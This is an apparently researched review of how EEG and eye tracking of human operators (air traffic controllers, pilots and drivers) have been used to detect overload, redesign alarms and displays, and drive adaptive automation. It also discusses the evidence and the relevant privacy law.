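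Smoothing also delays detection. With these numbers, flagged windows would reach a majority about 17 seconds after an overload starts, and the detector would miss most overloads shorter than that.

### Caps, sweat and glare

EEG electrodes need good contact with the scalp, and hair gets in the way. *The state of the art in assessing mental fatigue in the cockpit* (2026), a review of sensors worn on the head or aimed at the face, reports that wet electrodes give the best signal but take a long time to set up. Dry electrodes are quicker to set up but noisier. Shama and colleagues built spring-loaded pins into a virtual-reality headset and revised the design repeatedly over three years, going from 26 electrodes to 32. They reserved the last group of volunteers for testing because it had one of the most stable set-ups and all five members had completed all 90 trials.

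Electrodes on the forehead avoid most of the hair. *Assessing Region-Level EEG Contributions to Cognitive Workload Prediction* (Wong, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compared groups of electrodes in five public data sets. Frontal electrodes generally ranked above the full cap, including when tested on new people. The paper reports only ranks, so it does not show how accurate either would be. During two hours of ordinary computer use, the electrodes at the very front were less useful, probably because of eye and face movements.

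Movement is harder to deal with, because much of the cleaning still depends on human judgment. Radüntz and colleagues split each recording into 25 components and removed an average of 16 by hand. Kyprakis and colleagues also inspected components by eye. Their model takes only 0.08 milliseconds to classify a sample, but that excludes the cleaning and the ten seconds of recording. A live monitor would have to do all of this automatically. In the aircraft, an average of 19.2 of the 20 electrodes gave usable signals, though Taheri Gorji and colleagues warn that heat and sweat can degrade the signals.

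Remote eye trackers are easier to accept because they don't touch the person. However, glasses, screen glare, changing light and head movements can interfere with their readings, and people differ in their normal pupil size and blink rate. According to the cockpit review, both eye trackers and EEG will probably need to be calibrated for each person. EEG may need frequent recalibration because brain activity fluctuates over days and weeks. Even a six-minute calibration, like the one Aricò and colleagues used, would add noticeably to every shift.

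### Cars, cockpits and training

This kind of monitoring is most widely used in cars, where it relies on cameras. Under the EU's General Safety Regulation, all new cars, vans, lorries and buses have needed a distraction warning since July 2026. It must warn drivers who look at a defined area away from the road for more than 6 seconds at 20 to 50 kilometres an hour, or 3.5 seconds at higher speeds. A separate drowsiness warning has been compulsory in all new vehicles since July 2024, but manufacturers may base it on steering instead of a camera.

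A camera on the dashboard or steering column typically measures the direction of the head and gaze and how far the eyelids have closed, but it does not measure cognitive load. The cockpit review describes one system that used a web camera to detect signs of fatigue, such as yawning, with over 96 percent accuracy. Yawning is much easier to recognise than fatigue, and a person who yawns may not be fatigued.

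Drivers usually respond to attention warnings, but a response does not prove that they are paying attention. The US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reported in 2024 on 14 people who each drove a Tesla with partial automation for a month. They received 3,858 attention warnings and usually reacted within about three seconds. About half of the warnings came while the driver had at least one hand on the wheel, because the car measured steering force and the hand was not applying enough. A camera avoids that error, but it cannot show whether a driver who looks back at the road will act, as the test-track crashes with Volvo's employees demonstrated.

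Airlines are interested in monitoring for a different reason. Manufacturers and researchers are working on flights with only one pilot, or where one pilot rests during cruise. Nobody else in the cockpit would then notice if the pilot became too tired to supervise the automation. The review found no viable pilot monitoring system in operation. Its contributors know of no hardware or software that fully meets the requirements, which include processing signals in real time, keeping the pilot's view clear and being quick to remove in an evacuation.

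The review suggests a method that could detect attention that eye tracking misses. If the speed indicator and the altimeter flicker at different rates, the EEG shows activity at those same rates, and the activity is stronger for the instrument the pilot is attending to, even without a direct look. In a 45-minute vigilance test with a barely visible flicker, this response weakened before people's attention lapsed. The test used a simple clock display, so it doesn't show whether the signal would be detectable amid the noise of a cockpit.

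The review recommends starting with pilot training on the ground. The next steps would be to store brain and eye recordings with the flight data, then use them for alerts, and finally let the aircraft adapt or take over. The instruments suit training because an instructor knows which failure is coming and can replay where the trainee looked, as with Lyu's readable gaze rules for pilots. A controller's instructor could check in the same way whether a trainee scanned both aircraft before a conflict. A false alarm in a simulator leads only to a short conversation. The instructor can also make difficult events as common as he likes, which reduces the base-rate problem.

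### Consent and the law

Under EU data protection law, an employer cannot easily rely on consent to record a supervisor's eye movements or brain activity. Employees must give consent freely, and European regulators consider this unlikely in most employment relationships because an employee may fear the consequences of refusing. The employer usually needs another legal basis, such as a safety obligation, and may collect only the data its purpose requires. Stricter rules apply when the data reveal information about a person's health.

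Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has also banned AI systems that infer emotions in the workplace from biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons. Its preamble excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue from "emotion", and gives the detection of fatigue in professional pilots and drivers as an example. A drowsiness monitor for controllers should therefore fall outside the ban.

Cognitive load is not listed on either side of that line. Estimating how much of a controller's capacity a task takes up is not obviously inferring an emotion, but the two can be hard to separate. Frustration is one of the six NASA-TLX scales, and Wong and colleagues trained models to predict ratings on each scale. An employer who used the frustration model at work would probably need the safety exception. In its February 2025 guidelines, the European Commission interprets that exception narrowly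 and does not allow general monitoring of stress levels on health or safety grounds.

The Act also classes AI systems as high-risk if they monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour, or allocate tasks based on individual behaviour or traits. Software that reassigned aircraft between controllers based on the controllers' readings might qualify. The employer would then have to inform the workers and ensure human oversight. These duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them.

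The General Safety Regulation goes further in protecting car drivers. It requires warning systems to process the data within the vehicle, give no third party access and delete the data immediately after processing. The cockpit review, by contrast, proposes storing a pilot's EEG with the flight data. This could help accident investigators, but it would also leave a record that an employer might want to see after a poor landing.

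Colorado and California added neural data to the sensitive categories in their privacy laws in 2024. California's law covers people in their role as employees, but Colorado's does not. California defines neural data as information from measuring the nervous system, and excludes anything inferred from non-neural data. A controller's EEG would count as neural data under California's law, but a workload estimate based on the controller's gaze probably would not.

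## How have the measurements been used to redesign displays and alarms?

Many of the problems with monitoring people at work matter less when researchers use the instruments to test a design. Volunteers wear the EEG cap in a simulator for an afternoon, and researchers can average the results over many people. The researchers only need to know whether people as a group do better with the new display than with the old one, not one controller's cognitive load at a given moment.

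Ideally, researchers start by recording operators as they use the existing interface to handle planned events, such as an aircraft that ignores a command. They then identify the events that operators missed or handled late, and use the gaze recordings to help explain why. If an operator never looked at a warning, the designer can move it or make it more noticeable. A long search suggests a poor layout. If the operator looked at the warning and did nothing, as nine pilots did with the VNAV ALT label, clearer wording or better training may help. EEG may show when in a scenario load peaks, but not which part of the screen is involved.

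The researchers then change the design and compare the old and new versions using similar events. Preferably each person uses both versions, with the order varied between people so that practice favours neither. Missed events, errors and response times matter at least as much as the sensor readings, because a change in gaze or EEG does not show that anyone does the job better. Few projects go through the whole cycle, and often researchers use the sensors only to evaluate a design that was not based on earlier sensor readings.

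### Highlighting mode changes in the cockpit

A strip at the top of an airliner's primary flight display, called the flight mode annunciator, shows what the automation is doing. Cranfield University's *How eye tracking technology could improve safety on the flight deck* explains that active modes appear in green and armed modes, which are waiting to take effect, in white. It cites Asiana Airlines Flight 214, which crashed at San Francisco in 2013, as evidence that unexpected changes on the strip easily confuse pilots. An earlier eye-tracking study by Björklund and colleagues found that pilots paid very little attention to the strip when they weren't expecting a change.

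The solution tested at Cranfield shows mode changes where pilots already look, by putting a green border around the speed, altitude or heading reading that the change affects. According to *Augmented visualization cues on primary flight display* (2019), pilots recognised the modes faster and more accurately with the border, and rated their workload lower. They also made more fixations, but shorter ones. Gaze research had helped to identify the problem, and eye tracking then helped to evaluate the new design.

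Shorter fixations alone would have been ambiguous. In an invented example, pilots using the old display look at the speed 10 times a minute for 0.6 seconds each, or 6 seconds in all. If the border lets them take in the mode at a glance, they might look 14 times for 0.4 seconds each, or 5.6 seconds in all. If the border makes them neglect the reading, they might look only 5 times for 0.4 seconds each, or 2 seconds in all. The average fixation is the same in both cases, so the researcher also needs the number of looks.

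The larger number of fixations in the Cranfield study makes it unlikely that people neglected the display. But people look at a border that suddenly appears whether or not they understand it, so the faster and more accurate answers are better evidence for the design. A border also cannot show what a mode will do later in the flight, which some of the pilots in the 747 study did not know.

Two other tests by the same research group show how hard it is to judge a display from pupil size. For *The evaluation of pilot's situational awareness during mode changes* (2016), Li, White and colleagues moved the mode strip to the glareshield, the ledge below the windscreen. The 19 participants, including professional and private pilots, had larger pupils with the strip in its old position, which would suggest that the new position required less effort. For *Visual scan patterns reflect to human computer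 interactions* (2019), Li, Zhang and colleagues compared two versions of the display that alerts the crew to faults. The 24 participants had larger pupils with the new version. The researchers attributed the higher load to its more detailed instructions for urgent situations, which they considered useful.

Both interpretations are plausible, but larger pupils were taken as evidence against the old design in one test and as an acceptable drawback of the new design in the other. Light could also have affected the results, because a strip just below the windscreen may expose the eyes to more light from outside, which narrows the pupils.

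### Alerts that controllers miss

When two aircraft are getting too close, French radar screens blink the word ALRT in red on an aircraft's label. In 2013, after several incidents in which controllers did not respond to an alert, a French safety group recommended improving the design of critical alarms.

Imbert, Hodgetts and colleagues (2014), in *Attentional costs and failures in air traffic control notifications*, compared the two existing kinds of alert with three new ones. Thirty air traffic specialists, mostly engineers, guided an aircraft along a route and clicked on any other aircraft that showed an alert. The alerts appeared at least 15 degrees of visual angle from the guided aircraft, well outside central vision. Each person received eight alerts of each kind.

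| Alert | Missed, out of 240 | Accuracy at guiding the aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Static coloured text | 20 | Higher than with dimming |
| Blinking coloured text | 21 | Higher than with circles or dimming |
| Yellow chevrons pulsing around the label | 0 | Higher than with circles or dimming |
| Circles closing in on the label from the guided aircraft | 0 | Lower than with blinking text or chevrons |
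| Rest of the radar picture dims and the label shakes | 0 | Lower than with either kind of text or chevrons |

The researchers used the eye tracker to split each response into the time before the first look at the alert and the time from that look to the click. People looked at the three new alerts sooner than at either kind of text. They looked at all five for about the same time, which suggests the old alerts were hard to notice but not particularly hard to read. The researchers could analyze areas almost 3 degrees wide because the aircraft were far apart, which is not always true on a real radar screen.

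People responded fastest to the circles and the dimming, but both harmed performance on the main task, guiding. Imbert and colleagues preferred the chevrons, which nobody missed and which did no measurable harm to that task. The researchers had told people to answer alerts immediately, even halfway through another command. In real work, a controller could finish the command first, which might reduce the harm from the circles. The dimming would still be a problem because the screen stayed dark for 20 seconds or until the person responded.

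Dehais and others tested a drastic remedy for attentional tunnelling, in which a person concentrates so hard on one task that they miss changes elsewhere. When people supervising an unmanned ground vehicle tunnelled, the remedy removed the information they were fixed on and showed a message in its place. Ten of the 11 people with this remedy made appropriate decisions, whereas 8 of the 12 without it tunnelled and neglected the alarms. In *Red Alert*, Saint-Lot, Imbert and Dehais (2020) later tried a much milder way of interrupting the controller to counter tunnelling.

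The Red Alert design adds a flash to the blinking text. An orange-red layer covers the whole screen for 0.3 seconds at 15 percent opacity, so every aircraft stays visible. Twenty-two experienced controllers each handled two demanding 15-minute scenarios with six alerts, one scenario with the flash and one without. The researchers did not tell them what the flash meant.

The controllers detected 69.4 percent of the alerts with the flash and 57.9 percent without it, a gain of about 15 alerts out of 132. Their average response time fell from 9.7 to 6.4 seconds. The flash had no significant effect on how well they guided traffic or on their workload ratings.

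Half of the controllers said afterwards that they had understood the flash. The others had thought it was a fault in the software or screen, or a deliberate attempt to distract them. With the flash, the controllers who understood it detected 91.7 percent of the alerts, and the others detected 47.0 percent. Saint-Lot and colleagues sensibly conclude that controllers would need training, but training might not raise everybody to 91.7 percent. The controllers who understood the flash also responded faster in general, and the flash did not speed them up significantly more than it did the others. They may have been more alert or less overloaded, which would also have made it easier to work out what the flash meant.

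The researchers based the flash on the earlier eye-tracking comparison, but they did not record gaze or EEG when they tested it. The results therefore cannot show whether a controller who missed an alert had looked at it. The researchers suggest that eye tracking could later help trigger the flash only when a controller's attention has failed.

### Comparing controllers' interfaces with EEG

Aricò's group has used EEG to compare interfaces for airport towers, including remote towers, where controllers watch an airport on screens instead of through windows. In its remote-tower study, 16 professional controllers used a standard interface and one with added sound and vibration cues. They reacted faster to the relevant events with the cues, but their EEG workload index and skin conductance were also higher. Their workload ratings on the NASA-TLX questionnaire did not differ significantly. The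 researchers attributed the higher EEG index to greater engagement and considered the extra load acceptable because performance had not suffered.

In a 2018 test by the same group, ten controllers in a simulated tower located aircraft by ear. One version of the system made an aircraft louder when the controller turned his head towards it. The controllers did better with this version, and their EEG index fell, which the researchers considered an advantage.

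If researchers interpret a lower index as relief and a higher one as engagement, no result can count against a new interface. In both studies, the evidence for the new design is better performance, and EEG adds a possible explanation. The index would test the design if the researchers specified beforehand how large a rise was too much. Even then, a rise would be hard to interpret in the remote tower, because skin conductance increases with stress as well as engagement, and extra sounds and vibrations can affect the EEG directly.

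A fall in a supervisor's load is not always an improvement. An interface that does more of the work may lower the theta/alpha ratio because the controller has stopped following the traffic. To check for this, researchers can measure how soon controllers look at a new aircraft, as in the Munich simulation, or introduce a rare failure near the end of a quiet session.

### Alarm floods in a control room

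Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, consider eye trackers and EEG caps too intrusive for daily use in control rooms, so they examined how well the computer logs of a simulated formaldehyde plant could predict operators' errors. The 92 participants were mostly chemical engineering students. The first of four groups had a standard alarm system and paper procedures. The second had a system that prioritised important alarms, the third also had procedures on the screen, and the fourth also had an AI adviser that detected faults early and listed steps for dealing with them.

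Everyone faced three faults, the last of which set off a flood of alarms. The researchers estimated the chance of success with a Bayesian network, a model of how the probabilities of different events depend on one another. Its estimates were:

| Fault | Standard alarms | Prioritised alarms | On-screen procedures added | AI adviser added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 99% | 99% | 99% | 98% |
| Medium | 69% | 87% | 86% | 91% |
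| Alarm flood | 22% | 52% | 36% | 31% |

In the alarm flood, only prioritising the alarms made a statistically significant difference to the error rate. The apparent decline after that may be due to chance, since each group had only about 22 people. The AI adviser helped people recover faster from the two easier faults.

A second model, a logistic regression, gives almost the opposite order for the alarm flood, with the chance of success rising from 31 percent in the first group to 45 percent in the fourth. The model treated the group number as a single quantity with one coefficient, which pushes its estimates towards a steady trend. A plant manager who saw only these figures might buy the AI adviser to deal with alarm floods, but the experiment found no significant benefit from using it for them.

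The number of alarms and the type of fault were the best predictors of error in both models. The Bayesian network predicted 89.5 percent of outcomes correctly, but predicting failure in every alarm flood and success everywhere else would already be right about 82 percent of the time, according to the success rates in the table. The alarm count also covered the whole scenario, and a plant that is going wrong produces more alarms, so the count is partly a result of the error it is meant to predict. An early-warning system could use only the alarms from the first few minutes.

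The logs were used only to evaluate these designs, but the next redesign could start from the logs, which show that operators need help during the alarm flood. An eye tracker in the simulator could then show whether operators had failed to find the critical alarm or had found it and chosen the wrong action.

### Asking drivers to take over

A takeover request is a signal from a partly automated car that the driver must take back control. In *Your Interface, Your Control*, Gomaa, Engel and colleagues (2025) used a driving simulator to test where the request should appear and how early it should come. They also wanted to find out how a future system might adapt its requests to the driver.

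In the first test, 29 drivers did tasks on a tablet while the car drove itself. Seven seconds before a collision, a request appeared either on the windscreen, in the driver's line of sight, or on a screen to the right of the steering wheel. Drivers missed 3 requests on the windscreen and 15 on the lower screen, out of about 116 on each. When the researchers counted each missed request as a seven-second response, drivers responded an average of 0.62 seconds faster to requests on the windscreen.

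A camera recorded where the drivers looked, and software divided them into two groups by gaze pattern. The 14 drivers who looked at the road for longer missed 4 requests, while the 15 who looked longer at their tablets missed 14, 12 of them on the lower screen. The paper's discussion swaps the two groups and concludes that the drivers who watched the road did worse, so a system built on that conclusion would adapt to the wrong drivers.

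The advice on screen position has a similar problem. Gomaa and colleagues suggest using the lower screen for hazards in simple surroundings (slow city streets, in this test). But every event in the test was a hazard, and on those streets drivers responded about 0.75 seconds faster when the windscreen display was used. The data support using the windscreen by default, which they also recommend elsewhere in the paper.

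In the second test, 37 drivers received a warning 4, 8 or 12 seconds before the car stopped driving itself. Drivers rated the shortest warning as more rushed than the longest. On average they took over after about 2.7, 3.4 and 3.7 seconds, respectively, so they used only about one of the eight extra seconds that the longest warning gave them. None of the gaze measures changed significantly with the length of the warning.

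The EEG index, based on theta and alpha, showed no significant effect of anything the researchers varied, which they attribute to the movements involved in driving. The index did not distinguish the busy city from the quiet countryside, although drivers rated the countryside as less demanding, so the lack of a difference between warning times does not show that they were equally demanding. The researchers recommend 12 seconds of warning in busy surroundings and 8 in simple ones. This may be sensible, but they found no evidence that the effect of the warning time depended on the surroundings.

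Drivers may check their mirrors too little after a takeover. On quiet roads, 4.1 percent of their fixations were on the mirrors after a takeover, compared with 7.7 percent when people drove by hand throughout. The difference was similar in the city. A designer could add information about traffic behind the car to the takeover request, then test whether drivers change lanes more safely.

### When EEG and ratings disagree

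Yim, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Discrepancies in Mental Workload Estimation*, found a similar conflict when they used EEG to evaluate data visualisations. Nineteen people answered easy, medium and hard questions about charts. On the NASA-TLX, they rated the medium and hard questions as more demanding than the easy ones, but the EEG estimates did not differ significantly between any of the three levels. On individual questions, some people reported low load when the EEG estimate was high, or high load when it was low.

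Yim and colleagues suggest that EEG may detect mental effort that people are unaware of. Their evidence is that frontal theta was raised when people reported low load but the EEG estimate was high. However, the classifier used theta signals as input. If it labels recordings with more theta as high load, those cases will tend to show more theta whatever its cause.

The classifier may also have failed to measure load from the charts at all. The researchers trained it separately for each person on a memory task, in which people judged whether a coloured square was in the same place as one or three steps earlier. It distinguished the one-step task from the three-step task with 99.4 percent accuracy, but the training and test data came from the same short recordings. When the researchers trained a classifier on 18 people and tested it on the nineteenth, average accuracy was 50.6 percent, about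 the same as guessing, and individual results ranged from 0 to 99.9 percent. Because theta seems to depend strongly on the task, success with coloured squares is weak evidence that the classifier works for charts.

When measures disagree like this, a designer should first check that each one responds to a clear difference in load on the same kind of task. Before comparing two radar displays, for example, researchers could record controllers using the old display in light and heavy traffic. If the EEG index does not rise with traffic, it should not influence the choice of display. In the chart experiment, the ratings at least separated easy questions from harder ones, so they are the better guide there.

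If both measures pass this check and still disagree, the designer should give performance the most weight. Suppose that controllers catch more conflicts with a new display and rate it as no harder to use, but their EEG index is higher. The designer can replay the moments when the index peaked, see where the controllers were looking and ask them what they were doing. A longer session would show whether the extra effort leads to mistakes. If performance is the same with both displays, the designer can make the events harder until people start to miss some, then compare the displays again.

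## Does it help when the system adapts to the operator's readings?

Adaptive automation changes how much it does, or what it shows, according to the operator's state or the situation. A redesigned alert, by contrast, looks the same whether the controller is overloaded, half asleep or fine. When sensors measure the operator's state, the system works as a closed loop. It takes a reading, compares it with a threshold, changes the automation or the display if the reading has crossed it, and then measures again. The change affects the operator, so it also affects the next reading.

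### Negative and positive feedback

Pope and colleagues chose among EEG indices of engagement using a feedback loop that switched a steering task between manual and automatic. With negative feedback, the person has to steer when engagement falls and the computer takes over when it rises, which counteracts the change. Positive feedback reinforces the change, so a person whose engagement is falling gets even less to do.

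Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person's index rises towards 0.40 while he steers and falls towards 0.20 while he watches, and that the threshold is 0.30. Under negative feedback, he steers until the index passes 0.30, then watches until it drops below 0.30, so the index stays near the threshold and the task switches often. Under positive feedback, he keeps steering while the index is above 0.30, which pushes it towards 0.40, and keeps watching while it is below 0.30, which lets it fall towards 0.20. The task then switches only when a chance fluctuation carries the index across the threshold. If an index does not respond to the task at all, both rules should produce about the same number of switches. Comparing the number of switches under the two rules therefore shows whether an index responds to the task, without requiring an independent definition of engagement.

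Freeman also tested whether the loop improved performance, which Pope and colleagues had not reported. His system responded to whether the index was rising or falling, not to its level, and alternated between negative and positive feedback every four minutes. The average steering error was 11.07 under negative feedback and 12.03 under positive, a difference of 8 percent. Because of technical problems, these figures come from only 18 of the 36 students.

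Comparing negative with positive feedback is a weak test of the system's usefulness, because nobody would install the positive version. With the index that worked best, negative feedback also produced more switches, so people steered for shorter stretches. That alone may have improved their steering, regardless of their EEG readings. The advantage of negative feedback did not differ significantly between the three indices, although only one of them had produced the expected pattern of switching. With six people per index, the experiment could easily have missed a difference.

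*A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System* (Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues) describes later experiments in which the same research group again found better steering, this time with a system that responded to departures from each person's baseline. But *Application of Physiological Self-Regulation and Adaptive Task Allocation Techniques* (Prinzel, Pope and Freeman, 2001) reports that in a 1997 experiment, adaptation improved performance only when workload was very low or very high, and worsened it in between.

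An adaptive system designed to provide negative feedback can create positive feedback if it misclassifies the operator's state. If it classifies the rising theta/alpha ratio of a person falling asleep as overload, it will take work away, which makes the person sleepier and raises the ratio further. An open-loop monitor with the same error would display a wrong value but wouldn't change the person's workload.

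Delay is another problem. With the 30-second average and the typical threshold of 0.48 that Aricò and colleagues used, a jump in a trainee's unsmoothed score from 0.2 to 0.8 would take 14 seconds to switch the aids on, and when the score dropped back, they would stay on for another 16 seconds. A burst of work shorter than 14 seconds would not trigger them. A designer who wants a faster response can average over a shorter period and limit the flicker by using two thresholds, for example switching the aids on at 0.55 and off at 0.40.

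### Helping an overloaded controller

The twelve trainee controllers in Toulouse each handled two 15-minute scenarios, one with the adaptive system enabled and one without it. Traffic was easy for the first five minutes and hard for the last five. When the EEG workload index exceeded the trainee's threshold, the radar display changed in four ways:

- It showed only critical alerts.
- It gave the label of an aircraft calling on the radio a blue background until the trainee moved the mouse pointer over it.
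- It marked a possible collision with a box that shrank around the aircraft's label, in place of blinking colour.
- It hid aircraft that were not in the trainee's sector and would not cross it.

The system activated these aids significantly more often in hard traffic than in easy traffic (p = 0.04). With the system enabled, the EEG index in hard traffic was lower than without it (p = 0.04) and no longer differed significantly from the index in easy traffic. The trainees also responded faster (p = 0.045). Their NASA-TLX ratings were lower, but not significantly (p = 0.068). They rated each scenario as a whole, so the easy part may have diluted any difference in the hard part.

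The response times are the best evidence here because they do not come from the EEG. They are an average of seven intervals in trainees' use of the interface, such as the time from opening a menu to confirming a new altitude, adjusted for the number of aircraft handled. Two of the seven measured how long trainees took to abandon an action. Faster menu use probably leaves more time for the traffic, but the measure does not include missed conflicts or poor decisions, and the result is only just significant.

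The aids might also have worked as well, or better, if they had stayed on. The chevrons that Imbert and colleagues tested were harder to miss than blinking text. If the shrinking box has as large an advantage, a controller with a low workload should get the box too. Hiding aircraft is different, because a controller with time to spare may want to see traffic that will matter later.

### Giving a drifting controller more to do

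Di Flumeri and colleagues addressed the opposite problem in the Munich simulation, where the fourteen professional controllers had too little to do. The system checked the EEG vigilance index every five minutes. It reduced the automation if the controller's vigilance had mostly been low, and restored it when vigilance recovered.

With less automation, the controller had to accept each new aircraft himself, give it speed and altitude commands, and resolve any conflicts. The sector became larger, and questions about the traffic appeared on the screen. The system also used the eye tracker to highlight any aircraft that had flown 1.5 nautical miles since the controller last looked at it. An aircraft at 180 knots flies that far in 30 seconds.

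| Measure | Constant high automation | Adaptive automation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the scenario classed as low vigilance | 60% | 39% | p = 0.002 |
| Average vigilance index | 0.42 | 0.51 | p = 0.0023 |
| Fall in the index from the first five minutes to the last five | 49.9% | 21.4% | Not tested |
| Time before the first look at a new aircraft | 4 to 5 seconds | About 4 seconds | p = 0.045 |
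| Overall workload rating | 38 | 43 | Not significant |

In a 45-minute scenario, the reduction in low vigilance amounts to about nine minutes. The controllers' answers to a questionnaire about mind wandering showed no significant differences. The researchers point to lower average ratings for frustration and for thoughts unrelated to the task, but with so few controllers, these differences could easily be due to chance.

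The controllers may have looked at new aircraft sooner partly because the reduced automation required them to accept these aircraft by hand, which they could hardly do without looking at them. The earlier first look may therefore not be fully independent evidence that they were more alert. The evidence would be more convincing if they had also noticed something that neither version required them to deal with, such as an aircraft with a wrong label.

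Di Flumeri and colleagues had no performance measure that they could compare across the two scenarios, because the controllers had almost nothing to do under full automation. A rare automation failure near the end of each scenario would have provided one, but with fourteen controllers and one failure per scenario, the study could have detected only a large difference.

### Cues and takeovers triggered by gaze

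A system can respond to gaze without estimating load. In *Eyes on the Mission*, Jei, Demir and Sasangohar (2026) had 25 trainees, mostly officer cadets and student veterans, protect a simulated convoy. Each trainee directed three semi-autonomous drones that searched for missiles. The trainee also called in air strikes and held or rerouted the convoy when it was in danger. They worked with three 70-inch screens and a tabletop display. Twice in each trial, the researchers took the trainees away to do another task.

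An eye tracker in front of the central map recorded whether trainees looked at important changes. When a drone was destroyed or the convoy entered a threatened area, the system showed a message, a colour change or a blinking red box only if the trainee had not looked at the change within three seconds.

Each trainee did one trial with the cues and one without. The researchers scored each mission out of 100, with up to 50 points for the convoy's remaining health, 35 for speed and 15 for reports of late strikes. Scores were significantly higher with the cues (p = 0.013), but the improvement appeared only among trainees who did the unaided trial first (p < 0.001). For those who started with the cues, scores did not differ significantly between the two trials (p = 0.770).

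Practice alone could produce this apparently serious inconsistency. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the cues add 8 points and that practice adds 8 points to anyone's second trial. Trainees who start without the cues score 50 and then 66, so the cues appear to add 16 points. Those who start with the cues score 58 both times, so the cues appear to add nothing. The average of the two differences is 8, the true effect. Jei and colleagues balanced the order, so a practice effect of this kind would not bias their overall result.

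Two other explanations would matter more. The cues may help only people who already know the task, or trainees who began with the cues may have learned what to watch for and kept watching for it after the cues were removed. To tell these apart, Jei and colleagues recommend testing each person in only one of the two conditions.

How the cues worked is also hard to explain. In interviews, 88 percent of the trainees said they had not noticed them, and the cues did not significantly speed up trainees' first decision after an interruption. Jei and colleagues suggest that information can influence people's decisions without their being aware of it. Trainees may also have used the messages without realising that the study was testing them. A record of how soon trainees looked at each change after a cue appeared would help settle this.

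Under the three-second rule, the cue does not appear if the trainee glances at the right area, even if the trainee does not register the change. The rule would not have helped the 747 pilots who looked at the VNAV ALT label and did nothing.

*Attention Dynamics and Adaptive Decision Support in C5ISR* (2026), a related study of command tasks, used gaze-triggered visual cues, either alone or with a beep and a spoken message. The sound should help someone who is looking at another screen. But because both versions relied on gaze, comparing them cannot show whether triggering cues by gaze works better than showing them after every important event.

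MIT's Air-Guardian goes further, because it takes over the controls. In this system, the person flies and the automation watches. Yin, Chahine and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Cooperative Flight Control Using Visual-Attention*, trained a neural network on two hours of expert flying in a simulator. They then calculated which parts of the image most influenced the network's commands, and used the weighted centre of those parts as the place where the network was "attending". If this point was too far from the pilot's gaze, the network took control. (The rule printed as a formula in the paper has the condition the wrong way round, but the text makes the intention clear.)

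Six people untrained in the task each flew ten rounds with the guardian and ten without it. Their collision rate was 46 percent without the guardian and 23 percent with it. Outdoors, six people flew a real drone towards a red camping chair. With the guardian, the drone's top speed was about 30 percent lower, and its greatest distance from the direct route was about 17 percent shorter. In at least some of the outdoor tests, a network that imitated a human pilot replaced the eye tracker.

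The guardian may have prevented collisions for reasons unrelated to gaze. When it intervened, a network trained by experts replaced a beginner, so taking over at random moments might also have prevented collisions. A mismatch in attention also does not show whether the pilot's or the network's focus is wrong, since the pilot may be looking at an obstacle that the network failed to detect. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that when the pilot's and network's attention match, the system does not check whether the pilot's command is safe.

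### Does the timing matter?

All of these recent systems performed better than a version without the aid. That comparison tests the aid and its timing together, so it cannot show whether the system needed to measure the operator. Researchers can separate the two effects by adding other conditions.

| Readings-driven aid compared with | What an advantage would show |
|---|---|
| No aid | The whole package helps, for whatever reason |
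| Aid that is always on | Withholding the aid some of the time is useful |
| The same amount of aid at random times | The timing matters |
| Aid triggered by traffic or alarms | The sensors add something to what the computer already knows |
| Another person's schedule of aid (yoked control) | The match with the person's own readings matters |

In a yoked control, each participant receives the aids at the times when another participant's readings triggered them, so both get the same amount of help and the same number of switches. The comparison is stricter if the task also varies in difficulty. A yoked trainee in the Toulouse experiment would have received most of the aids during the hard traffic, because that was when his partner's index was high. If he did as well as his partner, the system could have triggered the aids using an aircraft count instead of the index.

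Adapting to the number of aircraft is a serious alternative to adapting to EEG readings, because it requires no electrodes or calibration. Hinss, Brock and Roy (2022), in *Cognitive effects of prolonged continuous human-machine interaction*, note that Airbus aircraft already suppress non-critical alarms during take-off and landing. That system adapts to the phase of flight without measuring the pilot's state, so it cannot detect when a pilot is tired or struggling. An EEG system has to detect this well enough to justify its extra cost and errors.

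Di Flumeri and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test randomly timed changes in automation. They expect these would also have helped, but less. Their system checked vigilance only every five minutes, so the adaptive changes were only loosely matched to the controller's state. Giving every controller five minutes of manual work in every fifteen might have kept them about as alert as the adaptive system did.

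The older laboratory experiments had better controls. In *Empirical Analysis of EEG and ERPs for Psychophysiological Adaptive Task Allocation*, Prinzel, Pope and colleagues (2001) randomly assigned 36 people to three groups. In the first group, each person's own EEG switched a steering task between manual and automatic. The second group followed the switching schedules of people in the first, and the third followed random schedules. The first group steered more accurately and reported lower workload than the other two. This is good evidence that the timing of the switches can matter, at least in a simple steering task.

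These results probably come from a single experiment reported in several places. Prinzel's dissertation, *A Psychophysiological Assessment of the Efficacy of Event-Related Potentials and Electroencephalogram* (1998), describes the same number of people in the same groups. The journal article by Prinzel, Freeman and colleagues (2003), *Effects of a psychophysiological system for adaptive automation*, has the same design. Counting the reports as three successful replications would overestimate the evidence.

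Bailey and colleagues did not find the same benefit in a more complicated task. Forty students steered, managed resources and watched for failures of an automated system at the same time. For half of them, their own EEG switched the steering between manual and automatic. For the other half, the steering switched at the same times as it had for the first half, regardless of their own EEG. The two groups did not differ significantly on any performance measure. Among students whose attitudes made them prone to complacency, those whose own EEG controlled the switching had better situation awareness.

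An experiment with 20 people in each group has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if that difference is at least about 0.9 standard deviations, which is large. The null result therefore doesn't rule out a moderate benefit. The finding about complacency is also uncertain, because it compares two groups of only about ten people and is one of many comparisons the researchers could have made.

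A 2007 drone experiment by Glenn Wilson and Christopher Russell gives stronger evidence that the timing of aid matters in a task similar to supervisory work. A neural network classified operators' physiological readings as high or low load while they controlled simulated drones. Aid triggered by high load improved performance compared with no aid, and improved it significantly more than randomly timed aid did. The improvement was also greater when the researchers chose the difficulty level that triggered the aid separately for each operator.

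Randomly timed aid is a useful control, but it is easy to outperform because some of it arrives when the operator doesn't need help. A simple rule based on the task's difficulty at that moment might have outperformed it too. The experiment supports using the operator's readings rather than random timing, but it does not show that those readings work better than measures of task difficulty.

### When the thermometer sits next to the heater

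Several of these studies judge the adaptive system partly by the same index that controls it. That index can reach the desired level even if the operator's cognitive load does not.

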